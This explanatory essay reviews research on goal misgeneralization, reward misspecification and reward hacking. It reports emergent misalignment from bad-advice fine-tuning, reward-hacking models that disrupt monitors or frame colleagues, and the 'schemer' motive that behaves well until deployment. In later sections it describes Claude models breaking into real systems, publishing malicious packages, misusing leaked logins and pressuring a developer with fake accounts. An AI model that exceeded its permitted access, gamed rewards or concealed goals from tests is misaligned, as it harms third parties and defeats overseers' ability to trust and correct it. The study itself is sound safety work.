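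Their explanation is that the agents respond to individual colour channels rather than to yellow as a single colour. A computer stores an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and a yellow object is bright in both red and green. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the red channel will choose a yellow gem over a green line because the green line isn't bright in that channel. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect the green line. Which channel an agent uses is arbitrary, and the agents split roughly evenly when the researchers offered them a red line and a green line on a black background. The choice between those lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so something else must also have mattered.

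"It prefers colour to shape" was a reasonable summary of the original trials, but it would have predicted the wrong choice for many agents in the test with the green line. The original trials compared two ideas that come naturally to humans, and the agents were using a third. The differences between seeds also matter for the targeting claim, because the same training procedure produced equally competent agents with different preferences. Some of these preferences were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If such agents turn up once in 512 runs, a researcher who trained 50 would have about a 9% chance of seeing one.

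Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single choice between two objects with a survey of each agent's preferences. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, and most of these agents then trained on a second object. Afterwards they tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. They gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

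P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. These agents had never had to choose between two objects in training, so the reward had not required their preferences to be consistent. The result also suggests that asking which goal an agent learned can be too coarse, since many agents had learned to like different objects to different degrees.

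Shape influenced these agents more than colour did, the opposite of the original result. Brown and Young attribute this to a known tendency of convolutional networks, which are designed for images. But the agents that preferred the yellow gem also used convolutional networks, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation.

Brown and Young also found that features rewarded in the first stage of training kept some of their value after the second, even if the second stage did not reward them. A trainer who considered only the latest reward could therefore misjudge where an agent's goal came from. They then built a simple model that predicts preferences from the training history. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. Such a model would be more useful to a trainer than a test of the finished agent, because it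 could predict which goal a training plan is likely to produce. So far it covers one kind of maze, and they trained each agent with only one seed, which the colour-channel results suggest is risky.

Behaviour can also fail to separate a goal from a belief. A mouse that runs to the corner may want the corner, or it may want cheese and take the corner to be where cheese is. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how much uncertainty this can leave even if everybody knows the goal. In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments and wants the best average outcome for patients, whose blood pressure is either normal or raised in the data (the example needs only two values). The AI might hold either of two theories about how blood pressure and treatment affect the outcome. Both fit all the data exactly. Now suppose that another drug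 sets everyone's blood pressure to one of these values:

| The AI's theory | Average outcome, treatment 0 | Average outcome, treatment 1 | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.8 | Treatment 1 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.4 | Treatment 0 |

An observer who had watched the AI only with ordinary patients could not tell which treatment it would choose. Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. Roughly, this is easier if the new condition was already common in the observed data, which is another reason for training and testing to include situations that distinguish between possible goals.

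*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which behavioural experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The situation must be fully observable, the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalize perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. Trained agents rarely act optimally or generalize perfectly, and even the CoinRun agents sometimes died or got stuck. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), a limited number of tests may also fail to identify a goal if the system can tell when it is being tested.

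Some proxies survive training because the reward cannot separate them from the intended goal. Suppose a model earns a reward whenever a checker accepts its answer, and the checker makes no mistakes during training. "Give the true answer" and "give the answer the checker would accept" then earn the same reward on every question. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a model trained like this may learn to simulate the checker instead of being honest. The two goals differ only on questions the checker gets wrong, where the reward would favour the wrong goal. Minimax regret can't fix this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is still correct on levels that distinguish the two goals, but if the adversary uses the same checker to calculate regret, a model that copies the checker will have none.

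## What does it show when an agent pursues what was rewarded but not wanted?

If a checker accepts some wrong answers and training produces a model that gives them, the optimizer worked and the people who wrote the checker made the mistake. This is *reward misspecification*, in which the training signal favours something the designer did not want. It differs from goal misgeneralization, where the signal is correct but the agent learns another goal that earned as much in training. Researchers don't always separate the two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the terms that mean the same as reward hacking or something close to it. But a designer has to change the signal to fix a misspecified reward, whereas training in more varied situations can prevent misgeneralization.

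Suppose a company wants a customer-service chatbot to solve customers' problems, and trains it by rewarding it whenever a customer clicks a button marked "solved". An observer who works out which goal the chatbot pursues can then ask whether the reward favoured that goal and whether the company wanted it.

| | The signal favoured it | The signal did not favour it |
|---|---|---|
| The company wanted it | The chatbot solves problems. The optimizer worked, and the signal captured the company's aim well enough. | The chatbot stays polite to rude customers, which has no effect on clicks. This is luck, or has a source other than this training. |
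| The company did not want it | The chatbot pesters customers until they click. The optimizer worked, but the signal captured the aim badly. | The chatbot ends every message with a proverb. This is a byproduct or a leftover that the signal did nothing to remove. |

"Favoured" has to mean selected *for* in Sober's sense, meaning that the trait itself contributed to the reward. For the proverbs, the test is whether the same message gets more clicks with the proverb than without it.

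The company can't take credit for the chatbot's politeness, and it has no reason to expect that politeness to survive another round of training, because the training signal doesn't reinforce it. The company may not deserve credit for the problem-solving either, if the chatbot already solved problems before the company trained it.

Pestering can therefore be better evidence of a strong optimizer than helpfulness is. Suppose that half of all untrained chatbots try to solve problems and one in a hundred pesters people. Finding a helpful chatbot after training favours "the training worked" over "the training had no effect" by a factor of at most 1/0.5 = 2. Finding one that pesters people can favour it by a factor of up to 1/0.01 = 100. This supports the limited targeting claim that the optimizer can instil goals the signal rewards. It does little to help a builder who can't write a signal for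 the goal they have in mind.

### The boat that went in circles

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

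The agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing. It turned in a large circle and timed its movements to hit each target just as the target reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

This is reward misspecification because circling earned more points than the agent could have earned by finishing the course normally. If finishing had earned more, the agent would have been stuck in a lower-scoring behaviour, and the optimizer would have been at fault. Someone who saw only a burning boat circling in a lagoon might well have guessed that the learning algorithm was broken. To tell the two apart, an observer has to work out how the reward signal scores both the behaviour the agent showed and the behaviour people wanted.

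Designers often add small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as rewards of this kind, and notes that they can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, a potential-based reward adds to the agent's score when it gets closer to the goal and subtracts the same amount when it moves away, so a boat that returns to its starting point gains nothing. The CoastRunners targets added reward every time the boat hit them and never subtracted any.

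If the signal is to blame, changing it should change the behaviour. OpenAI suggested several remedies, such as having the agent imitate human players, but reported no test of them on the boat. Rosu and Wang (2026) did change a faulty signal in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model, the auditor, to investigate other models and report any hidden bad behaviour. Their first two rewards scored each investigation on its own. One was based on how concerning the findings were, and the other on a yes-or-no verdict on models in which the researchers had planted a behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

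Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. This was harder to exploit, but they also had to include models with nothing hidden in them to keep false alarms rare. The resulting auditor, built on the small model Haiku 4.5, matched the much larger Opus 4.6 on their combined measure of quality. It is reasonable to attribute the original behaviour to the original rewards, but Rosu and Wang changed the mix of models as well as the scoring, so the improvement can't be attributed to the comparison method alone.

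### Where the goblins came from

In both those cases, the designers knew which signal to suspect, but the investigators in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) started with a strange habit and had to find its cause. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in harmless metaphors. Users and staff noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

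The investigators first looked at where the goblins appeared. At the time, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of these, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

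OpenAI took this as evidence that the model had not picked up an internet fashion, because a fashion should have spread more evenly. But it did not yet show that training was the cause, since a request for playful language might produce some goblins by itself.

To examine the rewards, the investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score the outputs with those words higher. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher, or how many datasets there were.

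This comparison measures selection *of* creature words, so it doesn't establish that the words themselves raised the scores. The outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. A sharper test would replace "goblin" with "bug" in a single output and score it again. OpenAI reports no such test, but concludes that it unknowingly gave especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

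The remaining third of the mentions occurred without Nerdy, where this reward did not apply. During training, the investigators tracked output with and without the Nerdy instructions and found that creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in both. They inferred that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. Some other reward that favoured creatures everywhere could also have caused the parallel rise, though the audit had pointed to the Nerdy reward in particular.

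So, at least at first, training favoured creature words directly only in the Nerdy setting, and their use elsewhere was a byproduct. But OpenAI also reuses its models' outputs in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce example answers. The investigators found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Once a word is in those examples, training favours it directly, whatever personality the user has chosen. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy setting and still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

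OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less after the personality was retired, but the model did not have to change for this to happen, because users had stopped sending it the Nerdy instructions. GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of creatures, and published a command that lets users remove that instruction.

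Because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, nobody could tell from a later model without goblins which change had worked. To find out, the company would need four training runs, covering every combination of with or without the reward and with filtered or unfiltered data, which is a lot of computing for a minor problem.

### Changing one ingredient

The model's outputs alone don't show whether the reward caused it to talk about goblins, because it is easy to invent an explanation that doesn't involve the reward. For example, language models learn from a lot of fantasy fiction, and people who enjoy fantasy games are often nerdy, so a nerdy model might talk about goblins.

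A controlled comparison is a stricter test. Researchers train two copies of a model from the same starting point, but change one part of the training for one copy. Every other influence is the same for both, including those nobody has thought of. If the copies differ by more than random variation between runs would produce, the change caused the difference.

The biologist Malte Andersson ran a comparison of this kind on long-tailed widowbirds, whose males have tail feathers about half a metre long. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes how, in a 1982 study, he trimmed the tails of some males and glued the feathers onto others. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully. Since gluing on feathers changes a male's tail and not his health, this result suggests that the long tail itself helps males mate, although the paper uses the species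 to illustrate a trait that merely accompanies fitness.

Soubki and colleagues apply the Price equation from biology to the outputs of a model in training. As long as each output keeps the same trait score, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which an update multiplies each output's probability. In one simulation, a simple program chose among 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. Each answer had a hidden quality, which determined its reward, and some answers also carried a mark that the reward ignored. They kept the reward the same and varied the correlation between the mark and quality. The mark became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. It could not spread if no answer carried it to begin with.

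Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Depending on the run, the questions came with no suggested answer or with one that was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured how much wrong suggestions swayed the model on 512 test questions, and the covariance closely matched the changes in that influence. Because the equation is true by definition, the match shows only that researchers can estimate the covariance from samples. It doesn't forecast what training will do, since the calculation uses the model's probabilities after each update.

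It is also harder to tell a byproduct from a selected trait in the arithmetic task than in the simulation, where the mark never helped. With four options, a random suggestion would be right 25% of the time. If suggestions are right 90% of the time, a model that is bad at arithmetic will earn more reward by following them, so training selects *for* following them, although nobody wrote a reward for it.

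Other researchers want to measure such influences in larger systems. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) introduces a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements would give researchers a shared way to compare and test arguments that are now mostly qualitative.

### From bad advice to malice

Training can have harmful byproducts. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, although no training example had taught it to.

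In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether any narrow fine-tuning damages a model or only training on wrong answers does. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then tested them on 44 prompts designed to draw out misaligned behaviour. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. One of them, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Within each field, the questions were the same for all three kinds of answer, so neither the topic nor fine-tuning in general could explain the difference.

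Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison using reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model. One grader rewarded inaccurate answers and another rewarded accurate ones. Only training with the first produced significant misalignment. This is more surprising than the fine-tuning result, because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on something the model already had.

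They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature was most active on text that quoted morally questionable characters. When the researchers strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and when they weakened it in the misaligned copies, the misalignment decreased. Here too they changed one thing and compared the results, but they changed it inside the model rather than in its training.

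Their explanation is that the model had learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, some of them nasty. A nasty character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening that character is one way to make the trained answers more probable. Doing so also strengthens the character's other habits. On this account, training selected the nasty character because it helped to produce the scored answers, and the suggestion to rob a bank is a byproduct that training never scored.

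The copies were also easy to repair. About 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment insecure code had caused, and a similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5%. The health examples didn't teach the model how to answer questions about ruling the world, so the researchers wanted its renewed good behaviour on those questions but had not directly trained it. That behaviour presumably came from the model's earlier training, which the insecure code had not erased.

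Two later papers suggest that the starting model and the form of the data both affect emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that the misalignment is broad but varies between test questions, and that the model's internal activity on the same questions before narrow fine-tuning predicts some of this variation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found that training on documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. The two datasets differ in both authorship and format, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

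### The same answers with a different instruction

If a model trained on bad answers becomes nasty more generally because a nasty character makes those answers more probable, then giving it another reason for the answers should weaken the effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tested this on a harmless example. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, and it learned both habits. They trained another copy on the same answers with an added instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish. When they removed the instruction, this copy answered in English and still often used capitals. A copy trained instead with an instruction about capitals answered in Spanish without the capitals.

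For insecure code, the method was to tell the model during training, "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When that instruction was removed after training, the model still wrote insecure code, but it had not learned the malice that usually came with this behaviour and was much less misaligned than a model trained on the same code without the instruction.

The instruction also worked on harmless data. Tan and colleagues had found that training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, caused some misalignment, while training it to express popular tastes did not. They suggest that the model treats odd answers as a sign of ill intent, and that the instruction explains those answers, so training changes the model's general character less.

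Any extra text might have had this effect, so they also compared two long, nearly identical instructions. One told the model that its code often contained a subtle error, while the other said only that users often ask for code. The instruction that mentioned the error reduced the misalignment, and the other did not.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, independently tested the same idea on more practical problems. In one experiment, they trained a model only on programs that cheated by passing the one test shown and failing on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later cheated less, and with two of the four instructions it wrote correct programs more often than before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one against using the language C#, did much worse. Small changes in wording could also matter. In a test of whether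 a model agrees with a user's wrong answer, the training instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

Reframing may also hide a trait instead of removing it. Tan and colleagues found that telling the finished model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, though they had never used that instruction in training. According to *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), other researchers have seen misalignment return under innocent prompts that resemble the training instruction, even when standard tests suggested it was gone.

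Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and co-authors, studied models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or in training documents, and then rewarded it for passing the tests. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated evaluations. Telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour.

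In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute with four models whose parameters are public. As a control, they ran the same reinforcement learning with the opportunities to cheat disabled. Cheating was easy to produce, but the misalignment was inconsistent. When the instructions described the cheats and told the model not to use them, most models became more willing to disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague. Their overall misalignment stayed low, at 6.4% in the worst of the runs the researchers singled out.

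The controls changed the interpretation of some results. One small model trained on documents about cheating reached an overall misalignment rate of 12.8%, among the highest in the study, but the version that could not cheat had also become more misaligned, so it was less clear how much of the misalignment came from cheating. Two of the four models became more misaligned after training on about 70,000 artificial documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. A researcher who compared only the original and final models would have attributed some of the documents' effect to the rewards. When the researchers combined the documents with the instructions, the largest model became significantly less misaligned.

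Reframing has given mixed results in reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared it with penalties for detected cheating, and the best interventions performed about as well as a model that had no opportunity to cheat. But when Golechha and colleagues trained a small model under six different instructions, it learned to cheat under all of them, and the runs that used reframing had the highest rates of disrupting monitors and framing colleagues. In another of their experiments, two runs of the same small model that differed only in their random seed framed a colleague 65% and 39% of the time. Because they trained only once with each instruction, their results can't show whether the instruction or the seed made the difference.

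## Does good behaviour in language models show that their training worked?

The developers of language models choose goals for their models and publish them, whereas nobody chose a goal for people before natural selection produced them. Anthropic's constitution describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave, from avoiding extremist content to expressing empathy. If a model behaves as described in a document written before its training, the developer can't have chosen the goal to fit the result.

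These documents can also affect training directly, because developers train models on text that describes the intended character and reward answers that fit it. Human ancestors had no concept of fitness for selection to act on, but a language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human writing early in training. It could understand honesty without being motivated by it, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that understanding it early makes the motivation more likely.

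Carlsmith, who wrote this shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, also thinks that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He complains that people who worry about AI often treat a chatbot's bad behaviour in a new situation as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. He is right that both are evidence, though a single good reply may be very weak evidence.

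The case for crediting developers with their models' values is therefore much stronger than the case for crediting evolution with the desire for status. The developers specified a detailed target, and their models come close to it across a huge range of requests, many of which nobody anticipated. Several companies have also done this with several generations of models.

### Marking models against their makers' documents

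*SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of models against their makers' published documents. An automated system turned the documents' statements into test cases, and language models judged the answers. Anthropic's models followed their document most closely, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84% on Claude's constitution. OpenAI's models tended to do better on statements about avoiding judgemental refusals and presenting varied political opinions.

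Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, took rules from eleven documents, including the constitution, the Model Spec, laws and financial regulations. They kept the rules that an AI could obey or break in a single response, and wrote four prompts for each: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. A judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then marked the answers. A model's score was

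1 − Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where vᵢ is the average violation of rule i, from 0 for full compliance to 1 for a clear breach. The weight wᵢ is 5 for rules that the document words as strict requirements and 1.5 for softer ones.

Scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.88. Two Claude models failed 0.0% and 9.1% of the strict rules that applied to them in Anthropic's constitution, while GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the ones that applied to it in OpenAI's Model Spec. But OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, within days of the first Model Spec, so GPT-4o's result may be weak evidence of how well OpenAI can train a model to follow that document.

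Scores also depend on the judge. When Rhodes and Singer had two other models mark the same answers, the ranking of the tested models didn't change, but one model's score varied by as much as 0.22. A figure such as 84% is therefore hard to interpret alone, and a developer who wants to call it a success should choose the judge and the pass mark beforehand.

If training had instilled one company's document in particular, that company's models should follow it better than other models do. Rhodes and Singer also tested models from companies that had written neither document, to measure how hard each document is to follow. Suppose a Claude model scores 0.85 on the constitution and 0.75 on the Model Spec. If unrelated models score 0.80 and 0.70, the constitution is easier by 0.10 for all of these models, and Claude has no special advantage on it. After correcting the real scores in this way, Rhodes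 and Singer could not distinguish the advantage from zero.

This doesn't mean that the training failed. Both documents call for honesty and helpfulness, so a model that is generally well behaved will do well on both. A better test would use only the points on which the documents differ, just as we can tell whether a mouse is after the cheese or the corner only in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. It would also score each model against the version of the document that existed when its training began. OpenAI updates the Model Spec frequently, and if a company revised its document to match what its models already did, their scores would rise without any change in the models.

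### Several motives that earn the same reward

In December 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out the *behavioral selection model*, a way of predicting which motivations training will produce. It starts from *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside an AI that influence what it does. A pattern has a lot of influence if the AI would act very differently without it. Training gives more influence to patterns that cause highly rewarded actions. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions the AI expects to lead to a particular result.

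Their example is an AI that writes programs. Its reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a *reward model*, a second network trained to rate answers. A simplified version of their causal graph looks like this:

action → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → later consequences

Deployment is the period when people use the AI for real work. To predict whether a motivation will gain influence in deployment, one works out what it would lead the AI to do in training, then traces how those actions would affect the motivation's influence in deployment. An AI that wants reward will pass the tests and score well with the reward model. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future will do the same if it understands its situation, because it needs influence in deployment to get them.

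A motive can also gain influence without being on this path. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the file where developers record its rewards. If it can edit the file, it will do that instead of the task, and training will not strengthen the motive. If it can't, it has to pass the tests, which raises both the recorded number and the real reward. The same motive can therefore spread or disappear depending on what the AI can do.

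Mallen and Shlegeris describe three families of motive that can earn the maximum reward:

| Family | What the AI wants | What it would probably do in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Influence in deployment, or a close cause of it such as reward | Keep doing whatever earns reward or keeps it in use |
| Schemers | A later consequence of having influence, such as paperclips in the distant future | Try to gain lasting power |
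| Kludges | A mixture of narrower things, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | Anything from behaving much as in training to seeking power, depending on the mixture |

When all three families behave identically in training, the reward can't favour one over another, so the outcome depends on which motives a network tends to learn. Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because one general motive covers every situation, while speed may favour kludges, because a habit takes less reasoning than a plan. The number of possible goals also favours schemers, since a vast range of long-term goals would give an AI a reason to behave well until deployment. One commenter objected that counting possible goals is not a valid argument without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. That seems right, and for the same reason an unaimed process need not produce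 every goal equally often.

The motive that developers intend often earns slightly less reward in training than some other motive would. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 tests contain mistakes. An AI that wants to write correct programs will pass 990, while one that wants to pass tests will pass all 1,000. But training rarely produces the behaviour that earns the most reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have earned more, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from human text. The intended motive could survive training for the same reason.

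Companies also test models before release and retrain or reject those that do badly, which adds another round of selection. For example, a company can credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that cares only about reward will accept and reveal itself, but a schemer has a reason to refuse, because it wants to reach deployment. This test can therefore remove the reward-seeker and leave the schemer. If developers keep adjusting the training until a model passes, the test also becomes part of the training signal, like the Friday test on fractions. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

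In a 2026 clarification, Mallen explained why a model's motive matters even when it doesn't affect behaviour in training. Current models often cheat to get reward. If a general desire for reward causes the cheating, a more capable model with that desire might get reward in inventive ways, including by manipulating people. The cheating could instead come from a mixture of narrow motives that fit the training tasks, which would be less likely to lead to unprecedented plans.

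Mallen also accepted an objection from a commenter, Habryka, that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection. An AI that thinks about its own aims may revise them, and Mallen says this might be the main influence on what AIs want. The model also leaves out culture. Mallen attributes a huge amount of human motivation to culture rather than to selection among our ancestors, and expects AIs that share memories and messages to change one another's motives too. These omissions matter most for the durability claim, because a goal could change during use even if training had instilled it perfectly.

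### What human text had already taught

Before alignment training, a language model has learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including many patient and honest explanations. Alignment training may mostly select a decent character that the model could already imitate, much as training on bad advice seems to select a nasty one. If so, developers deserve credit for the selection, but their success is weak evidence that they could instil a goal that isn't found in human writing.

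A researcher could separate the two causes by measuring the model before alignment training. This would involve giving the pretrained model a short instruction to act as an assistant, marking its answers against the constitution, and repeating the test after alignment training. If the score rose from 70% to 84%, the later training would account for only the 14-point increase. The developers influence even this baseline, because text from the internet now includes conversations with chatbots and the published constitution.

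A stricter test would use rules that a model could not have learned from human writing. Suppose a developer lists twenty harmless choices, such as whether to give metric or imperial units first, tosses a coin for each, and trains a model to follow the results. Habits picked up from human text would match all twenty tosses by chance only about one time in a million. A perfect match would therefore be strong evidence for a targeting claim about small habits, but not for one about motives such as staying honest under pressure.

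### An audit with a known answer

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and co-authors gave a model a strange goal and then tested whether other researchers could find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about the supposed errors of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors but not others. The finished model also exploited errors it had only read about. The description "it does whatever it thinks reward models score highly" therefore predicted its behaviour better than a list of the errors it was trained to exploit.

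This is better evidence for the targeting claim than ordinary politeness. Marks and co-authors chose the goal beforehand, human text is unlikely to have produced it by default, and the errors kept out of the second stage of training distinguished it from a set of memorized habits. But it is only one goal, and the model needed documents that stated what reward models supposedly rate highly.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data, examining the model's internal features and prompting it in unusual ways. The fourth team failed. It could exchange messages with the model but could not see its training data or internal activity. Most people who judge a language model by its behaviour have only the access that the fourth team had.

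A clean audit can still be useful evidence. Suppose auditors find a hidden goal in three out of four models that have one, and never report one that isn't there. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of a hidden goal should lower that to about 6% after a clean audit. But four teams with different access are too few to establish that detection rate, and a game with only one model, which had a hidden goal, can't measure false alarms. A goal that arose by accident might also be harder to find, since no training document would describe it.

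### Claude on the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that its tests had not anticipated. Claude models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to break into a practice system and retrieve a secret. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real systems unrelated to the exercises. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

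In July, Anthropic had said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. If so, the models' goals might have been fine and only their beliefs wrong, but behaviour alone often doesn't show which is at fault. To investigate, Anthropic's researchers went back to particular moments in the record, changed the evidence the model saw, and reran it from there.

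The researchers found that Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence out of context. Separate copies, shown each output on its own, judged 79% to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified outputs as real only about 1% of the time. The researchers then added signs that the internet was real at the point where the model was about to commit to the malicious package. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, the same as before.

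The model abandoned its original route every time only when it was told outright that the host was on the public internet. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. So the model's belief made some difference, but only certainty was enough. Anthropic withdrew its July explanation and concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly.

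Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a different company, responded to different evidence. It had already acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real. Adding a record that the company's website had existed for years made no difference, and the model still acted against the company in about two thirds of runs. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The two models therefore broke into real systems for different reasons, although Anthropic had trained them towards much the same character, and they need different corrections.

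The incidents are direct evidence against a strong claim that trained behaviour is durable. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe, because they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. But some of the intended behaviour survived. In these four cases the models kept working on their assigned exercises, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done.

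A less reassuring case appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which concerns tests where the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

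Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the exercises in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But whenever the newer models did serious harm, they had first written, correctly, that the environment was simulated. This makes it hard to predict what they would do in a real system. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they are aware of being tested.

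A controlled comparison gives clearer evidence that training can change this behaviour. Anthropic took a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 and trained it with a wider range of tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries. In one such kind of task, the assignment is impossible and the model earns reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic's researchers then scored how far each version bent its reasoning to justify going on, from 1 to 10, with lower scores better:

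| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Partly trained copy | 5.2 |
| After training with more boundary tasks | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |

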